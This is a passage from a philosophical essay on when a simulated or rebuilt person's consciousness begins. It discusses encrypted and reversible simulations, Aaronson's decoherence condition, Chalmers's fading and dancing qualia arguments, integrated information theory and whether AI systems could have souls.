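That assumption doesn't make her a physicalist. Chalmers accepts it as a law of nature and still rejects physicalism, because he thinks the law could have been different. The encryption doesn't give him another reason to reject physicalism, because a physicalist can choose Taylor's first option and say that some facts are hard to compute from everything there is.

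Taylor replies that an experience has to come from some process. If reading Alice's experience off the physical facts takes an immense computation, Taylor asks where that computation happens, since there seems to be nowhere in reality for it to happen. But the immense computation is what an outsider would need to break the cipher. The encrypted run alone produced Alice's states, and it happened in the computer over a period of weeks. If that run is enough for Alice's experience, nobody has to break the cipher for her to have it. Taylor's question would be a good one if experience required someone or something to interpret the computer from outside, but she gives no reason to think it does.

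### One run, two lives

In *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, Wegloop and Vach start from the same technology as Taylor but reach almost the opposite conclusion. Taylor assumes that a simulation can be conscious and asks what encryption shows about physics, while Wegloop and Vach use encryption to argue that no simulation can be relied on to give its subject the experiences the original person would have.

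They use a simple cipher, which they admit may not be secure. Decrypting a number means dividing it by the key and keeping the remainder. The table shows how a single number can hold two bits, one readable only with key 3 and the other only with key 5.

| Bit with key 3 | Bit with key 5 | Encrypted number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 |

Multiplying 10 by 16 gives 160. With key 3 the remainder is 1, which is correct because "1 and 1" is 1. With key 5 the remainder is 0, which is also correct because "0 and 1" is 0. One multiplication has carried out two different operations. Wegloop and Vach show how to do this with other pairs of prime keys and any circuit, so one run could simulate both Alice hearing someone ask her name and Alice watching a cat play with yarn.

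They then assume that a simulation that behaves exactly like a person has the same experience as that person. The run behaves like Alice answering a question when it is decrypted with one key, so it should have that experience. It should also have the experience of watching the cat, because it behaves that way when decrypted with the other key. Yet there was only one run, and encrypting and decrypting the data shouldn't have contributed to the experience. If they did, identical strings could produce different experiences depending on where they came from, and Wegloop and Vach think nobody could then deliberately simulate a particular experience. That worry seems exaggerated, because an engineer who encrypted Alice's data would know where the string came from.

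A simpler answer is that the run produces both experiences. Wegloop and Vach consider this, but object that it would imply that experiences occur nearly everywhere. They imagine a shaken box of sand. Someone chooses grains whose positions encode the input to a simulation, then waits until the same grains happen to encode the output. If the box counts as running the simulation, so will a great many other things.

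But the sand, like Putnam's rock, matches only what happened on one occasion, so Chalmers's conditions exclude it. They don't exclude the cipher, because changing one of the encrypted numbers changes both decrypted computations as it should. A number's remainders after division by 3 and by 5 are separate facts about it, so the arithmetic carries out two computations at once. Chalmers was already willing to accept that a computer running two suitable programs together could have two minds.

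The cipher also doesn't encode every other life. Key 7 turns the 10 in the table into 3, which isn't a bit. To include a third life under key 7, someone would have to build it in from the start, using numbers up to about 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, whereas numbers up to about 15 were enough for two. Each additional life takes more memory, just as it would if the computer simulated the lives separately.

The argument does refute the claim that identical behaviour guarantees identical experience. Few functionalists would defend that claim after considering lookup tables. Wegloop and Vach allow that there may be another reason to connect particular programs with particular experiences, so their title is stronger than their conclusion.

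### Running a mind and then undoing it

Encryption makes a run unreadable, while uncomputing removes every trace of it. Quantum computers often have to uncompute because their advantage depends on interference between different possible histories of a computation, and leftover intermediate results prevent that interference. Once the computer has its answer, it reverses its steps until its working memory is back in its starting state.

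A simple example is a system whose state is a number from 1 to 10. Each step doubles the number, subtracting 11 if the result is above 10, so four steps from 1 give 2, 4, 8 and 5. Each reverse step halves the number, adding 11 first if it is odd, so four reverse steps from 5 give 8, 4, 2 and 1. The system is then back in its initial state, with no record that it ever changed.

Aaronson asks what would happen if the steps simulated your brain. Would you have the same thoughts again, perhaps backwards, while the computer undid the steps? Or would there be no experience at all, since the procedure ends where it began?

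The reverse half isn't a run of Alice, because her own rules don't produce each state from the one before. A toothache makes her wince in the forward half, but in the reverse half the state in which she winces comes first and leads to the state in which her tooth hurts. A functionalist who defines a toothache by what it causes has good reason to deny that she feels it a second time. Someone who thinks each state carries its own experience, whatever produced it, should say that she feels it again. She wouldn't notice anything unusual, because in every state she remembers the same things she remembered in the forward half.

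It is hard to see how later steps could prevent an experience that already finished during the forward half of the computation. If Alice had a toothache on Monday, undoing the computation on Tuesday would remove her memory of it, but people often forget pains that they did have.

### Aaronson's condition

Aaronson tentatively proposed that there was no toothache on Monday either. He suggested that a conscious system must produce irreversible *decoherence* as part of its normal operation. Decoherence occurs when a quantum system leaves so many traces in its surroundings that its possible histories can no longer interfere with one another. On this proposal, a conscious system continually amplifies microscopic fluctuations into lasting records that others could copy. A simulation that a quantum computer can perfectly undo has to avoid leaving such records, so it would not be conscious at any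 stage. In reply to a comment on the talk, Aaronson said the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

It also excludes Boltzmann brains, hypothetical observers that form by chance in the distant future of the universe and vanish almost at once. It does not exclude ordinary computers, which constantly give off heat and so leave irreversible traces. Aaronson instead excludes them because they have a *clean digital abstraction layer*. A system has such a layer if an outsider could in principle copy a description of it without destroying the system, and then use that description to predict its behaviour extremely well, treating any quantum effects as ordinary random noise. Nobody knows whether a brain has one.

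So a digital simulation of Alice would be unconscious whether or not anyone encrypted it. A simulation that amplified real microscopic fluctuations might be an exception, but Aaronson points out that the fluctuations wouldn't be encrypted, so they would leak information about her. Of the six moments, only the biological brain at moment 6 would clearly remain a candidate, and only if brains turn out to have no clean digital layer.

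Aaronson says of this condition, "I don't have any a-priori argument that I find convincing", and recommends it because it resolves so many puzzles. That is some reason to take it seriously. But a rule that only left-handed people are conscious would also resolve the puzzles about encrypted brains and Boltzmann brains, so resolving many puzzles can't be enough to justify a rule.

The condition can also make present experience depend on later events. A commenter called wolfgang imagined a quantum computer that emits light through a channel with a mirror at the far end. If the mirror reflects the light back, the computation can still be reversible, but if the light escapes into space, it can't. Whether Alice has a toothache now would then depend on the later position of a distant mirror. Aaronson accepts that being certain whether a system meets his condition might require waiting billions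 of years to see whether its traces come back. Taylor rejects this kind of dependence for the key, and it seems no more plausible for the mirror.

A related objection is that perhaps nothing is irreversible. In some model universes, everything that spreads out eventually returns. Aaronson speculates that our universe is different because its expansion lets light carry some records permanently out of reach. If cosmologists found otherwise, he would give up the proposal rather than conclude that nobody had ever been conscious.

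Physicists discuss reversible minds in work on Wigner's friend, a thought experiment in which one observer treats another as a quantum system. In one version, the friend is a human-level AI running on a quantum computer, and the experimenter can undo the observation it makes. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) reports a theorem by Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel that six assumptions about such an experiment can't all be true if quantum theory is right. One assumption, called Friendliness, is that if another party shows cognitive ability at least equal to one's own, the thoughts it communicates are as real as one's own. If Aaronson's condition is correct, a friend whose observation the experimenter can undo has no conscious thoughts, however intelligently it answers.

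Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, argues that the theorem also needs to assume that the number of thinking agents stays the same throughout the experiment. He thinks this number might naturally vary, even if quantum theory describes only one world. He also doubts that cognitive ability is the right test, and suggests that the case for Friendliness requires consciousness. If he is right, physicists can't settle what the experiment shows without deciding when its participants exist.

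### Whether decryption could create a person

Suppose someone finds the key after the encrypted Alice has lived through a simulated year. *contra scott alexander (?)* considers the possibility that she is conscious only when someone decrypts her, so neither the encrypted run nor the decryption is enough by itself. The post treats this as strange because the decryption might come a century later, and something would have to keep track of which strings had come from encrypted minds.

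Decryption is also the wrong kind of process to supply what was missing, because it makes each string readable without calculating any of Alice's states from the one before. If the person with the key decrypts only the last state, the rest of the year never appears in readable form. Decrypting every state in order would replay the year. So decryption could create Alice only if a record or a replay could, and anyone who believes that should already believe she existed in the pencil line or its replay.

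One commenter in *celene's thoughts on consciousness* disagrees because a "decryption" can do any amount of the computation, for instance by filling in the details of a rough one. That is true of decoders in general, including those that supply the content of a static record, but here the key is short and the encrypted run has already done all the simulating. Another commenter adds that if people can check whether they have the right key, they could decrypt by guessing and testing keys with very little memory, which doesn't look like the work of a mind.

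A mind might still come into existence just after decryption, if the owner of the key loads Alice's last state into an ordinary computer and starts a new, unencrypted run from there. Anyone who thinks that encrypted runs are unconscious but unencrypted ones are conscious should say that the first experience happens in this new run. The person who has it would remember the whole of the past year, including a toothache in March, but would be wrong to think she had felt the toothache.

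## How physicalist and qualia-based theories date the beginning

*The "Scary problem of Qualia"* presents the six-part question as a difficulty for people who think consciousness is physical. The only alternative its author considers is that electron clouds carry "little tags" marked "consciousness". The commenter who thought the choice between physics and qualia made no difference imagined a case in which qualia are something extra and you rescue simulated people from their program. They thank you and go on to write papers about consciousness. You can still ask when they came into existence, and the extra ingredient doesn't help you answer.

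The commenter is right about the tags. To date the beginning of Alice's experience, you would need to know which electron clouds have tags and when they get them. Tags might appear when a computer starts to simulate her, or only living tissue might have them. Either answer would be a bridging principle, and physicalists need one too.

### The strength of the link and its shape

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, separates two questions about the laws that connect matter with experience. The first, on which physicalists and property dualists disagree, is whether these laws are necessary, so that experience is nothing over and above the physical process, or could have been different, like the law of gravity. The second is which physical properties the laws involve. Candidates include a particular chemistry, a quantum effect and a pattern of causes among a system's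 parts.

The date depends on what the law links to experience. If it links experience to living neurons, Alice's experience begins at moment 6. If it links experience to a computation, her experience begins when something first performs that computation. Whether the law could have been different doesn't affect the date, just as whether water could have had a different boiling point doesn't affect when a kettle boils.

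*From cacophony to hierarchy* similarly distinguishes the hard problem of what consciousness is from the "mapping problem" of which kinds of organisation go with which experiences. Physicalists, idealists, panpsychists and property dualists can all work on the mapping problem, as can substance dualists who believe that laws connect minds with bodies. The paper sets aside views on which nobody could discover such a mapping. These views hold that no law connects mind and body, that it is a brute fact whether something is a subject, that a link exists but humans can't understand it, or that experiences have no effects and so leave no evidence.

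These views differ in their consequences for the puzzle. Someone who thinks experiences have no effects can still believe in a law that fixes exactly when Alice's experience begins, although the law would be hard to discover. If there is no law at all, nothing about the computer or the brain fixes the date.

### Theories against the six moments

The answers depend on details the original story doesn't specify, so the table below uses one version. In this version, nobody has lived Alice's life before. The drawer at moment 2 is a very large conventional computer that calculates her life state by state. The decoder at moment 3 only reads the finished trajectory. The table leaves out the reader whose brain the decoder stimulates, since the reader was already conscious. The computer at moment 4 carries out a run. The brain at moment 6 works by itself and is physically just like a natural one.

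"Yes" means that Alice has experiences at that moment, and "silent" means that the theory needs a further assumption before it gives an answer.

| Theory | 1. Line | 2. Drawer | 3. Decoder | 4. Computer | 5. Chip | 6. Brain | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicalism alone | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Yes | A physical duplicate of a conscious brain is conscious, but nothing follows about other objects |
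| Identity theory | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | An experience is a type of brain state, assuming that only neural tissue can be in it |
| Biological views | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Experience needs living tissue |
| Computational functionalism | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | The drawer, computer and brain produce each state from the last; the line and chip store states and the decoder reads them |
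| Integrated information theory | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Experience needs a physically integrated system, and conventional computers and records aren't integrated in the right way |
| Illusionism | No | Silent | No | Silent | No | Yes | "Yes" here means only an impression of experience; whether a computer can have one needs a further theory |
| Property dualism alone | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Yes | Whatever the law is, it already gives experience to brains like this |
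| Property dualism with Chalmers's law | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Experience follows functional organisation |
| Substance dualism | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | It depends on when a body or machine gets a soul |
| Panpsychism | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Yes | The parts may have experiences throughout, but a rule must determine when they make up Alice's |

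Without a bridging principle, physicalism and property dualism have the same entries. Adding Chalmers's law to property dualism gives it the same entries as computational functionalism. Identity theorists and computational functionalists are usually physicalists, but they disagree with each other about moments 2 and 4, so knowing that someone is a physicalist doesn't tell you when they think Alice begins.

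Integrated information theory (IIT) also shows this, because philosophers who disagree about what kind of theory it is can all accept its answer that the computer is not conscious. Albantakis and her co-authors list physicalism among their assumptions. Brette, in *Notes on consciousness. (IX) Why Integrated Information Theory fails*, calls IIT a kind of property dualism, because it assigns mental states to arrangements of matter without reducing them to states of matter. Pautz (2018), in *What is IIT?*, thinks it offers a simple theory of the link between consciousness and the physical world that both reductionists and their opponents could use.

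Illusionists such as Keith Frankish deny that phenomenal consciousness exists, so strictly speaking they would say that Alice's begins at none of the six moments. But they accept that attention, memory and self-monitoring give people a powerful impression of having private, indescribable qualia, and they can ask when Alice first has that impression. Biologists similarly gave up the idea of a special life force but can still ask when an organism begins. Critics object that having the impression of pain is already an experience, which would mean that illusionists are dating the start of experience after all.

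Panpsychists face the combination problem, which is to explain how the simple experiences of particles could add up to one mind like Alice's. Some panpsychists instead start with a conscious universe that divides into individual minds, and they need a rule for when Alice separates from the rest. Campero and colleagues mention a possible version in which only carbon has the right inner nature for consciousness. This would exclude a silicon computer at moment 4, but pencil lead is mostly carbon too, as one commenter joked in the 2012 discussion. Even a carbon panpsychist therefore needs a rule about organisation to exclude a mind in the pencil line.

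Biological theories can also disagree about timing within moment 6. Ned Block suggests that consciousness may need the brain's electrochemical signalling, in which one cell releases chemicals that open channels in the next. On that view, Alice couldn't begin before the neurons the engineer grew were signalling to one another. The biochemist Nick Lane traces the origins of feeling to the electrical gradients that all living cells maintain across their membranes. If he is right, a precursor of feeling would be present in the first cells the engineer grew, long before the tissue had any of Alice's thoughts.

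### Why physicalism doesn't imply computationalism

Physicalism implies that two things have the same experiences if they match in every physical respect, while computational functionalism implies this if they perform the same computation. The original post confuses these two kinds of match when it infers from physicalism that a matching logical structure is enough for a mind. A computer simulating Alice is physically very different from her brain, so physicalism doesn't imply either that their experiences match or that they differ.

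Physical facts determine both whether a machine is multiplying and whether a cloth is wet. So a physicalist can think that experience is like multiplication, in which case the simulation might have it, or like wetness, in which case it might not. A physicalist must deny that a zombie could have exactly Alice's brain, but needs another argument to deny that a computer could run exactly her program without being conscious.

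People sometimes try to provide that argument with the Church–Turing thesis, which holds roughly that a simple kind of computer can calculate anything that any step-by-step method can. *From cacophony to hierarchy* reports that Gualtiero Piccinini calls this the "Church–Turing fallacy". The thesis is about methods of calculation and doesn't imply that brains work by such methods. Even if a computer could in principle calculate everything a brain does, any computer we could build might take too long, and the simulation might not preserve whatever experience depends on. Computational functionalists differ from other physicalists mostly in holding that the simulation would preserve it.

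Roger Penrose rejects an earlier step in the argument. He thinks consciousness depends on quantum gravity effects in the brain that no computer can calculate. This is a physical theory, but if it is true, a digital simulation of Alice may not even behave like her.

### Fading qualia

Chalmers argues that the computer and the brain should have the same experiences, and both physicalists and property dualists can accept his argument. He defends the *principle of organizational invariance*, which holds that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system has the same kind of experience. His combinatorial-state automata describe this kind of organisation, in which separate parts affect one another. The description must be detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation, and he thinks the level of neurons is probably detailed enough.

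The argument supposes that the principle is false and looks for an unacceptable result.

1. Suppose that a system called Robot has silicon chips where Chalmers has neurons. It has the same functional organisation as Chalmers but no experience.
2. There is then a series of systems between the two. In one, a chip replaces a single neuron and sends out whatever signals the neuron would have sent. In later ones, chips replace larger and larger groups, until no neurons are left. All these systems behave in the same way.
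3. Somewhere in the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing one neuron could switch off a whole field of experience. Chalmers points out that no known fundamental law has a jump like this in it.
5. If it fades, there is a system in the middle called Joe. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but perhaps experiences only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache and feels only a twinge.
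6. Joe would be conscious, attentive and rational, yet wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. Since this is very implausible, Robot probably has experiences after all.

Searle had imagined a different outcome, in which the patient realises he is going blind as the chips go in and tries to say so, but hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to the thought that he is going blind, because the remaining neurons are doing what they did before the operation, when he was thinking about the red object. A physicalist can't place the thought in a mind separate from the brain, as a dualist could.

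Another reply is that real people are sometimes badly wrong about their experience. Some blind patients, for example, insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that those patients' ability to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

A harder objection to answer is that we have no reason to trust Joe. Anyone who denies that Robot is conscious already thinks that chips with the right organisation can produce false reports of bright red. Joe has many of the same chips, so they would expect his reports to be unreliable too. We have good evidence that rational people are usually right about the intensity of their headaches, but it all comes from people with ordinary brains. Applying it to a half-silicon brain assumes that the material makes no difference, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

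Chalmers distinguishes Joe from Robot. If Robot has no experience, nobody is there to be mistaken, whereas Joe is a conscious person who can't get in touch with his own pain. Joe's case is certainly stranger, but an opponent can accept that such a strange operation would have a strange result. Chalmers doesn't claim to have a proof, and says only that denying the principle has worse consequences than people expect.

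The principle is also conditional. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that it could be true even if all conscious systems have neurons and similar cells, because the laws of nature might prevent any other material from having the right organisation. The argument then wouldn't show that silicon lacks experience, because no silicon system could have that organisation.

The argument applies to moment 4 only with a further step, because a conventional computer has no separate chip for each neuron. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who then double up on their tasks, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. A processor that updates a stored record for each of Alice's neurons does much the same thing as that person. If experience survives both the replacement and the doubling-up, the computer has it too.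 Someone could accept that experience survives the replacement but deny that it survives the doubling-up, because a single worker with a pile of records has very different physical connections from a network of chips.

### Dancing qualia

Even if Robot has experiences, they might differ from Chalmers's. Robot might see blue where Chalmers sees red and still call it "red". The fading argument doesn't exclude this, because the systems in between could see intermediate colours without being wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences were. So Chalmers gives another argument.

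1. Suppose that he sees an apple as red and that his silicon counterpart, in the corresponding state, sees it as blue.
2. Consider the systems with 10 per cent of the brain replaced, 20 per cent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable changes can't lead from red to blue, so some pair of neighbouring systems must have noticeably different experiences.
3. These two systems differ in at most a tenth of their material. An engineer builds the silicon version of that tenth and installs it as a backup in the system with more neurons, with a switch between the two circuits.
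4. When someone flips the switch, the subject's experience changes, perhaps from red to blue. Flipping it back and forth makes the colours dance.
5. But the functional organisation stays the same. The subject doesn't gasp, hesitate or think that anything has happened, even while staring at the apple.
6. Chalmers finds this even harder to believe than Joe's mistakes, and concludes that a system with the same organisation has the same experiences.

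He limits the replacement to a tenth of the brain because, if the switch replaced half, it might create a new person, and it would not be odd for a new person to fail to notice a change.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, objects to the final step. He thinks it is not at all absurd for introspection to miss a real change in experience if the front of the brain receives exactly the same input before and after the switch. A commenter on his post defended Chalmers, pointing out that he had granted that the scenario was logically possible.

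Schwitzgebel's objection seems right. To notice a change of colour, the subject has to compare the apple now with the apple a moment ago, and the parts of the brain that make the comparison receive the same signals either way. The subject would therefore notice nothing even if the experience had changed, so the failure to notice is poor evidence that it stayed the same.

Chalmers's best reply is that if experience could change without our noticing, we would have to doubt our own experience. The molecules in our brains change constantly, so the colours we experience might be changing all the time too. He sees no principled reason why a change to silicon should matter when a change of molecules doesn't. But an identity theorist has a reason, because a neuron with new molecules is still a neuron and a chip isn't. If experience depends on neural tissue, ordinary changes of molecules needn't alter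 it.

The argument also has a gap that matters more for an encoded mind than for a patient having brain surgery. A brain connected to a slow circuit can't be expected to function normally, so the argument doesn't directly cover a simulation that takes an hour to produce one second of Alice's life. Chalmers would apply it to a faster version of the same simulation. The slow version's experience could then differ only if speed itself changes experience, which he thinks would be arbitrary.

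The switch can't change the subject's past either, so the argument doesn't rule out that experience depends on history. Alice's history is unusual because a calculation produced her whole remembered childhood. But for her history to matter here, it would have to affect her experience without leaving a trace in her present physical structure. Chalmers finds that hard to believe, and adds that the fading argument can cover differences in history.

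Together the two arguments support what Chalmers calls *nonreductive functionalism*. On this view, the laws of nature in our world ensure that anything with the right organisation has experience, but experience needn't be the same thing as that organisation. He says the view is compatible with some forms of both property dualism and physicalism.

### Integrated information in a simulated brain

Under IIT, a conventional computer would not have Alice's experience, however detailed its simulation of her brain. *Consciousness*, the 2014 paper by Tononi and Koch, claims that such a computer would experience "next to nothing". It doesn't say "nothing" because, under the theory, some small parts of a machine could have tiny amounts of experience, though none of these would be Alice's.

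Campero and colleagues reproduce an example from the literature on IIT that shows why the theory separates experience from function. Three small systems each count to eight using three units that can be on or off, which gives eight possible overall states. An input of 1 moves the system to its next state, an input of 0 leaves it where it is, and after eight 1s it produces an output. The three systems behave identically and go through the same cycle of overall states, but their units are connected differently. By the theory's measure, one system forms a single whole with a rich structure, another forms a single whole with a much simpler structure, and the third splits into two smaller wholes.

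Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply the same reasoning to a computer. They consider pairs of systems built from simple on–off units. One system in each pair is a basic computer that stores its program in memory, as ordinary computers do, and simulates the other system. The computer reproduces the other system's function completely, but by the principles of IIT the two don't have the same experience. This result doesn't depend on what the simulated system does, so they think it could also apply to a computer that simulates the neurons in a human brain.

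Chalmers questioned why IIT excludes such computers. The theory applies to networks of interacting units, and a conventional computer can implement networks of that kind. Applying it also involves examining every possible way of dividing up a system and choosing the one with the most integration, which raises the question of why that wouldn't be the simulated network instead of the transistors. Campero and colleagues answer that, under the theory, integration is low at every level of description. When one simulated neuron affects another, the effect passes through underlying components such as a serial processor, so the simulated neurons don't influence one another directly as real ones do.

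Kanai and Ma test for structure by disturbing a system, and they accept that the computer itself can have that structure even when software rather than wiring determines the connections. If someone changes one of Alice's simulated neurons, the others will change as expected. For Kanai and Ma, this could be enough for consciousness, if consciousness depends on computational organisation at all. Supporters of IIT disagree because they count the physical components that carry the effect.

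Findlay and colleagues derive their result from IIT, so it is only as convincing as the theory. The result also implies a case like Joe's. If surgeons replaced parts of Alice's brain with small conventional computers that sent out the right signals, IIT would imply that her experience was shrinking while she described it exactly as before. Supporters of IIT have to accept this, though Schwitzgebel's objection suggests that it is less absurd than Chalmers thinks.

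IIT's exception for brain-like silicon could affect when Alice begins. The android's chip only stores data at moment 5, and if the android later thinks with a conventional processor, Alice still hasn't begun when it walks away. But the android might have a *neuromorphic* brain, built from neuron-like physical parts. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) gives neuromorphic machines as an example of machines that could be conscious under IIT. If that brain had the right connections, Alice would begin when it started working, before anyone built the biological brain.

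### The pretty hard problem

All these theories are attempts to solve what Aaronson (2019), in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness*, calls the *pretty hard problem*, which is to give a criterion for which physical systems are associated with consciousness. Ideally, the criterion would also cover what kind of consciousness each system has, and how much. The hard problem is more difficult because, for any description of the world, we can imagine the same world without any experience in it. A solution to the pretty hard problem doesn't have to explain why our world isn't like that.

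Solving the pencil-line puzzle requires almost exactly this. With a correct criterion, we could find the first of the six moments that meets it, without knowing why meeting it produces experience. Aaronson's own proposal, that conscious systems must leave irreversible traces, is an incomplete answer of this kind. In his 2014 talk, he calls it "silent on the explanation for consciousness" and tries only to draw a defensible line.

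He also points out that people often demand an explanation from their opponents that they can't give for their own views. A critic can ask why integrated computations are conscious and others aren't. But someone who thinks consciousness needs biology can be asked what is special about carbon, and someone who thinks everything is conscious can be asked what makes a stapler conscious. Since nobody has an answer, the question can't help us choose between the theories.

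Aaronson points out that there is no independent "consciousness-meter" that could check a criterion for consciousness. One method is to test the criterion on cases where nearly everyone agrees. He used this method against IIT in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist*. Pautz reports Aaronson's conclusion that very simple physical systems could be conscious under IIT, because they can have as much integration as one likes. In reply to a similar complaint, Brette says that a theory doesn't have to be intuitive. It isn't intuitive that the passage of time depends on how fast you move, but it seems to be true. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because physicists can test relativity by moving clocks, but nobody can check a simple circuit for experience in the same way.

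Physicalists and dualists have the same evidence here, and both have to guess how far results from human brains extend to a computer or a chip.

### What the two camps still disagree about

Suppose a physicalist and a property dualist both accept the principle of organizational invariance. When the computer starts at moment 4, they agree that Alice's experience has begun. They still disagree about another possible world with exactly the same physical facts. The physicalist thinks Alice must have the same experience there, while the dualist thinks she might have none, because the law that gives rise to her experience in our world might not hold in that one.

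Physicalists and dualists also describe what happened in our world differently. A physicalist who identifies the experience with the process holds that their beginnings are one event with two descriptions, as lightning and an electrical discharge are. A dualist holds that they are two events connected by a law of nature. That law could include a delay, so that the experience began half a second after the process did. But a physicalist could agree on the date by identifying the experience with what the computer was doing at that later time. Taylor's argument from encryption, if it worked, would be a reason to reject physicalism but not to date the experience differently.

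Dualists who think that experience has its own effects on matter are an exception. *From cacophony to hierarchy* describes a view on which mental properties emerge in complex systems and have new causal powers that the laws governing their smallest parts don't explain. If this is true of brains, a computer that calculates Alice's future from those laws alone will get it wrong. The simulated Alice might say nothing when the real one would say "ouch". The computer would then not be running Alice's mind, and engineers could discover this by comparing it with a living brain. So a dualist of this kind may reject moment 4 for a reason that most physicalists don't have.

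### Whether a soul must be supplied

Substance dualism is the only theory in the table that doesn't imply an answer for moment 6. If a person is a soul, or has one as an essential part, an exact physical copy of a human brain might not contain a person. The pencil line could describe every synapse, but it wouldn't contain a soul, and an engineer couldn't make one out of proteins.

Substance dualists can fill this gap with a law that a soul comes into existence, or joins a body, whenever matter has the right organisation. Thomas Aquinas held a version of this view about human embryos, which he thought received a rational soul only when their bodies had developed enough. The law works like the other bridging principles. If the right organisation is a working human brain, Alice begins at moment 6, and if a computation is enough, she can begin in a computer.

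The philosopher Brian Cutter considers the second possibility in *The AI Ensoulment Hypothesis*. He argues that if humans have immaterial souls and people eventually build artificial general intelligence, we should have at least middling confidence that some AI systems will have souls too. One of his arguments is that a dualist who met intelligent aliens would probably think they had souls, whatever their bodies were made of, and would then need a reason to treat an intelligent machine differently. His other argument relies on the conjecture that a physical system gets a soul whenever it is fit to have one, meaning roughly that its structure allows it to cooperate with a soul.

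This conjecture excludes the pencil line and the stored chip, which don't do anything that a soul could cooperate with. The computer is a less clear case. If cooperating means that the soul sometimes changes what happens, an ordinary digital computer seems badly suited to it, because the computer's program and data already determine each step. If a soul changed a stored 1 to a 0, the machine's error correction might change it back. A dualist could reply that the soul only has to receive experiences from the computer, not control it. But most substance dualists think that human souls affect human bodies, so they would need to explain why a machine's soul would not affect the machine.

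Other substance dualists reject any such law and hold that God freely decides which bodies receive souls. Two computers could then run the same program in the same way, but only one of them might contain a person. Some also believe that souls exist before their bodies do. Alice might then have existed before the pencil line, and the question at moment 6 would be when she arrived rather than when she began to exist.

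## How long a run must last and whether its start is sharp

Several theories date Alice's first experience to moment 4, when a computer simulates her. But the computer works through her life in small steps, and if someone switched it off after one step, or ten, it isn't obvious that anyone would have experienced anything.

### How many steps an experience needs

In *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, a short story by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a djinn wants a man to suffer over and over. It believes that a computation equivalent to suffering is as good as actual suffering, so it simulates the man and his surroundings one small step at a time. It first uses classical physics, then switches to quantum mechanics in case the classical version leaves something out.

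This is exhausting, so the djinn looks for a short cut. The quantum state of a closed system is a sum of states with definite energies:

ψ(*t*) = *c*<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−i*E*<sub>1</sub>*t*/ħ</sup>φ<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>e<sup>−i*E*<sub>2</sub>*t*/ħ</sup>φ<sub>2</sub> + …

Here φ<sub>1</sub> is a state with energy *E*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>1</sub> is a complex number that gives its weight, and ħ is a constant of nature. As time passes, each weight rotates at a steady rate and nothing else changes. Once the djinn has found the energy states, it can work out the man's state at any time *t* without calculating the states in between.

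The system that doubles a number, and subtracts 11 if the result is above 10, has a similar shortcut. If it starts from 1, its state after *n* steps is the remainder when 2<sup>*n*</sup> is divided by 11. For nine steps, 2<sup>9</sup> is 512, which leaves 6, so we can find the ninth state without going through the eight states in between.

The djinn then starts to worry. It could calculate the man's state for every nanosecond of his life, or only once a minute. If it calculates a tenth of the steps, does he suffer a tenth as much? Would a single step be enough, if he remembers suffering in it?

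A memory of suffering doesn't seem to be enough, since people remember pains they no longer feel. The effect of calculating fewer steps depends on how the djinn does it. Suppose an ordinary simulation uses 10,000 steps for each second of the man's life. A cruder one with 1,000 steps per second, each calculated from the one before, might still capture most of what his neurons do to one another. He would suffer for just as long, as a film with fewer frames per second isn't any shorter. With one step a minute, every nerve impulse would start and finish between steps, so the simulation would include none of the activity that might have been his pain.

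The short cut calculates each state from the energy states and the time, so changing one of the man's states would not affect the later ones, as in a replay. Each energy state also describes the whole man and his surroundings at once, so no separate part of the calculation plays the role of a neuron. A functionalist should therefore say that the suffering stopped when the djinn adopted the short cut, even if the djinn still calculated a state for every nanosecond.

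The djinn, by contrast, reasons that rewriting a state in terms of energies only changes the description, so it shouldn't have any physical effect. It wonders whether the suffering began as soon as it chose the starting state and the law, before it calculated anything. Then it accidentally imagines a slightly different state in which the man is very happy, and worries that it has created a great deal of happiness. But calculations that give the same answers can be different physical processes. If experience depends on the process, mathematical equivalence doesn't guarantee the same experience.

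None of this sets a minimum number of steps beyond the one needed for some state to produce another. A functionalist will require more, because functionalism defines a mental state such as a toothache partly by its effects, which take time. In the discussion under *The "Scary problem of Qualia"*, the commenter yobbobandana argued that a depiction of a conscious being could itself be conscious only if it could change, at least by storing new memories.

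Suppose the shortest possible experience lasts a tenth of a second, or 1,000 steps. If the computer stops after 999, nobody has felt anything. If it completes the thousandth, the experience might have begun at step 1 or only at step 1,000. If the earlier steps are part of the experience, it began at step 1, just as a waltz begins with its first step even though nobody could tell from that step alone that it was a waltz. If the earlier steps only caused the experience, it began at step 1,000. The difference is a tenth of a second for Alice, but six minutes of host time on a computer that takes an hour to simulate one second.

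### Pauses and the two clocks

Suppose a technician halts the computer after step 600 and restarts it a year later. A year of host time has passed, but no simulated time, because step 601 follows step 600 just as it would have without the pause. Nothing in Alice's state records the pause, so she can't notice it.

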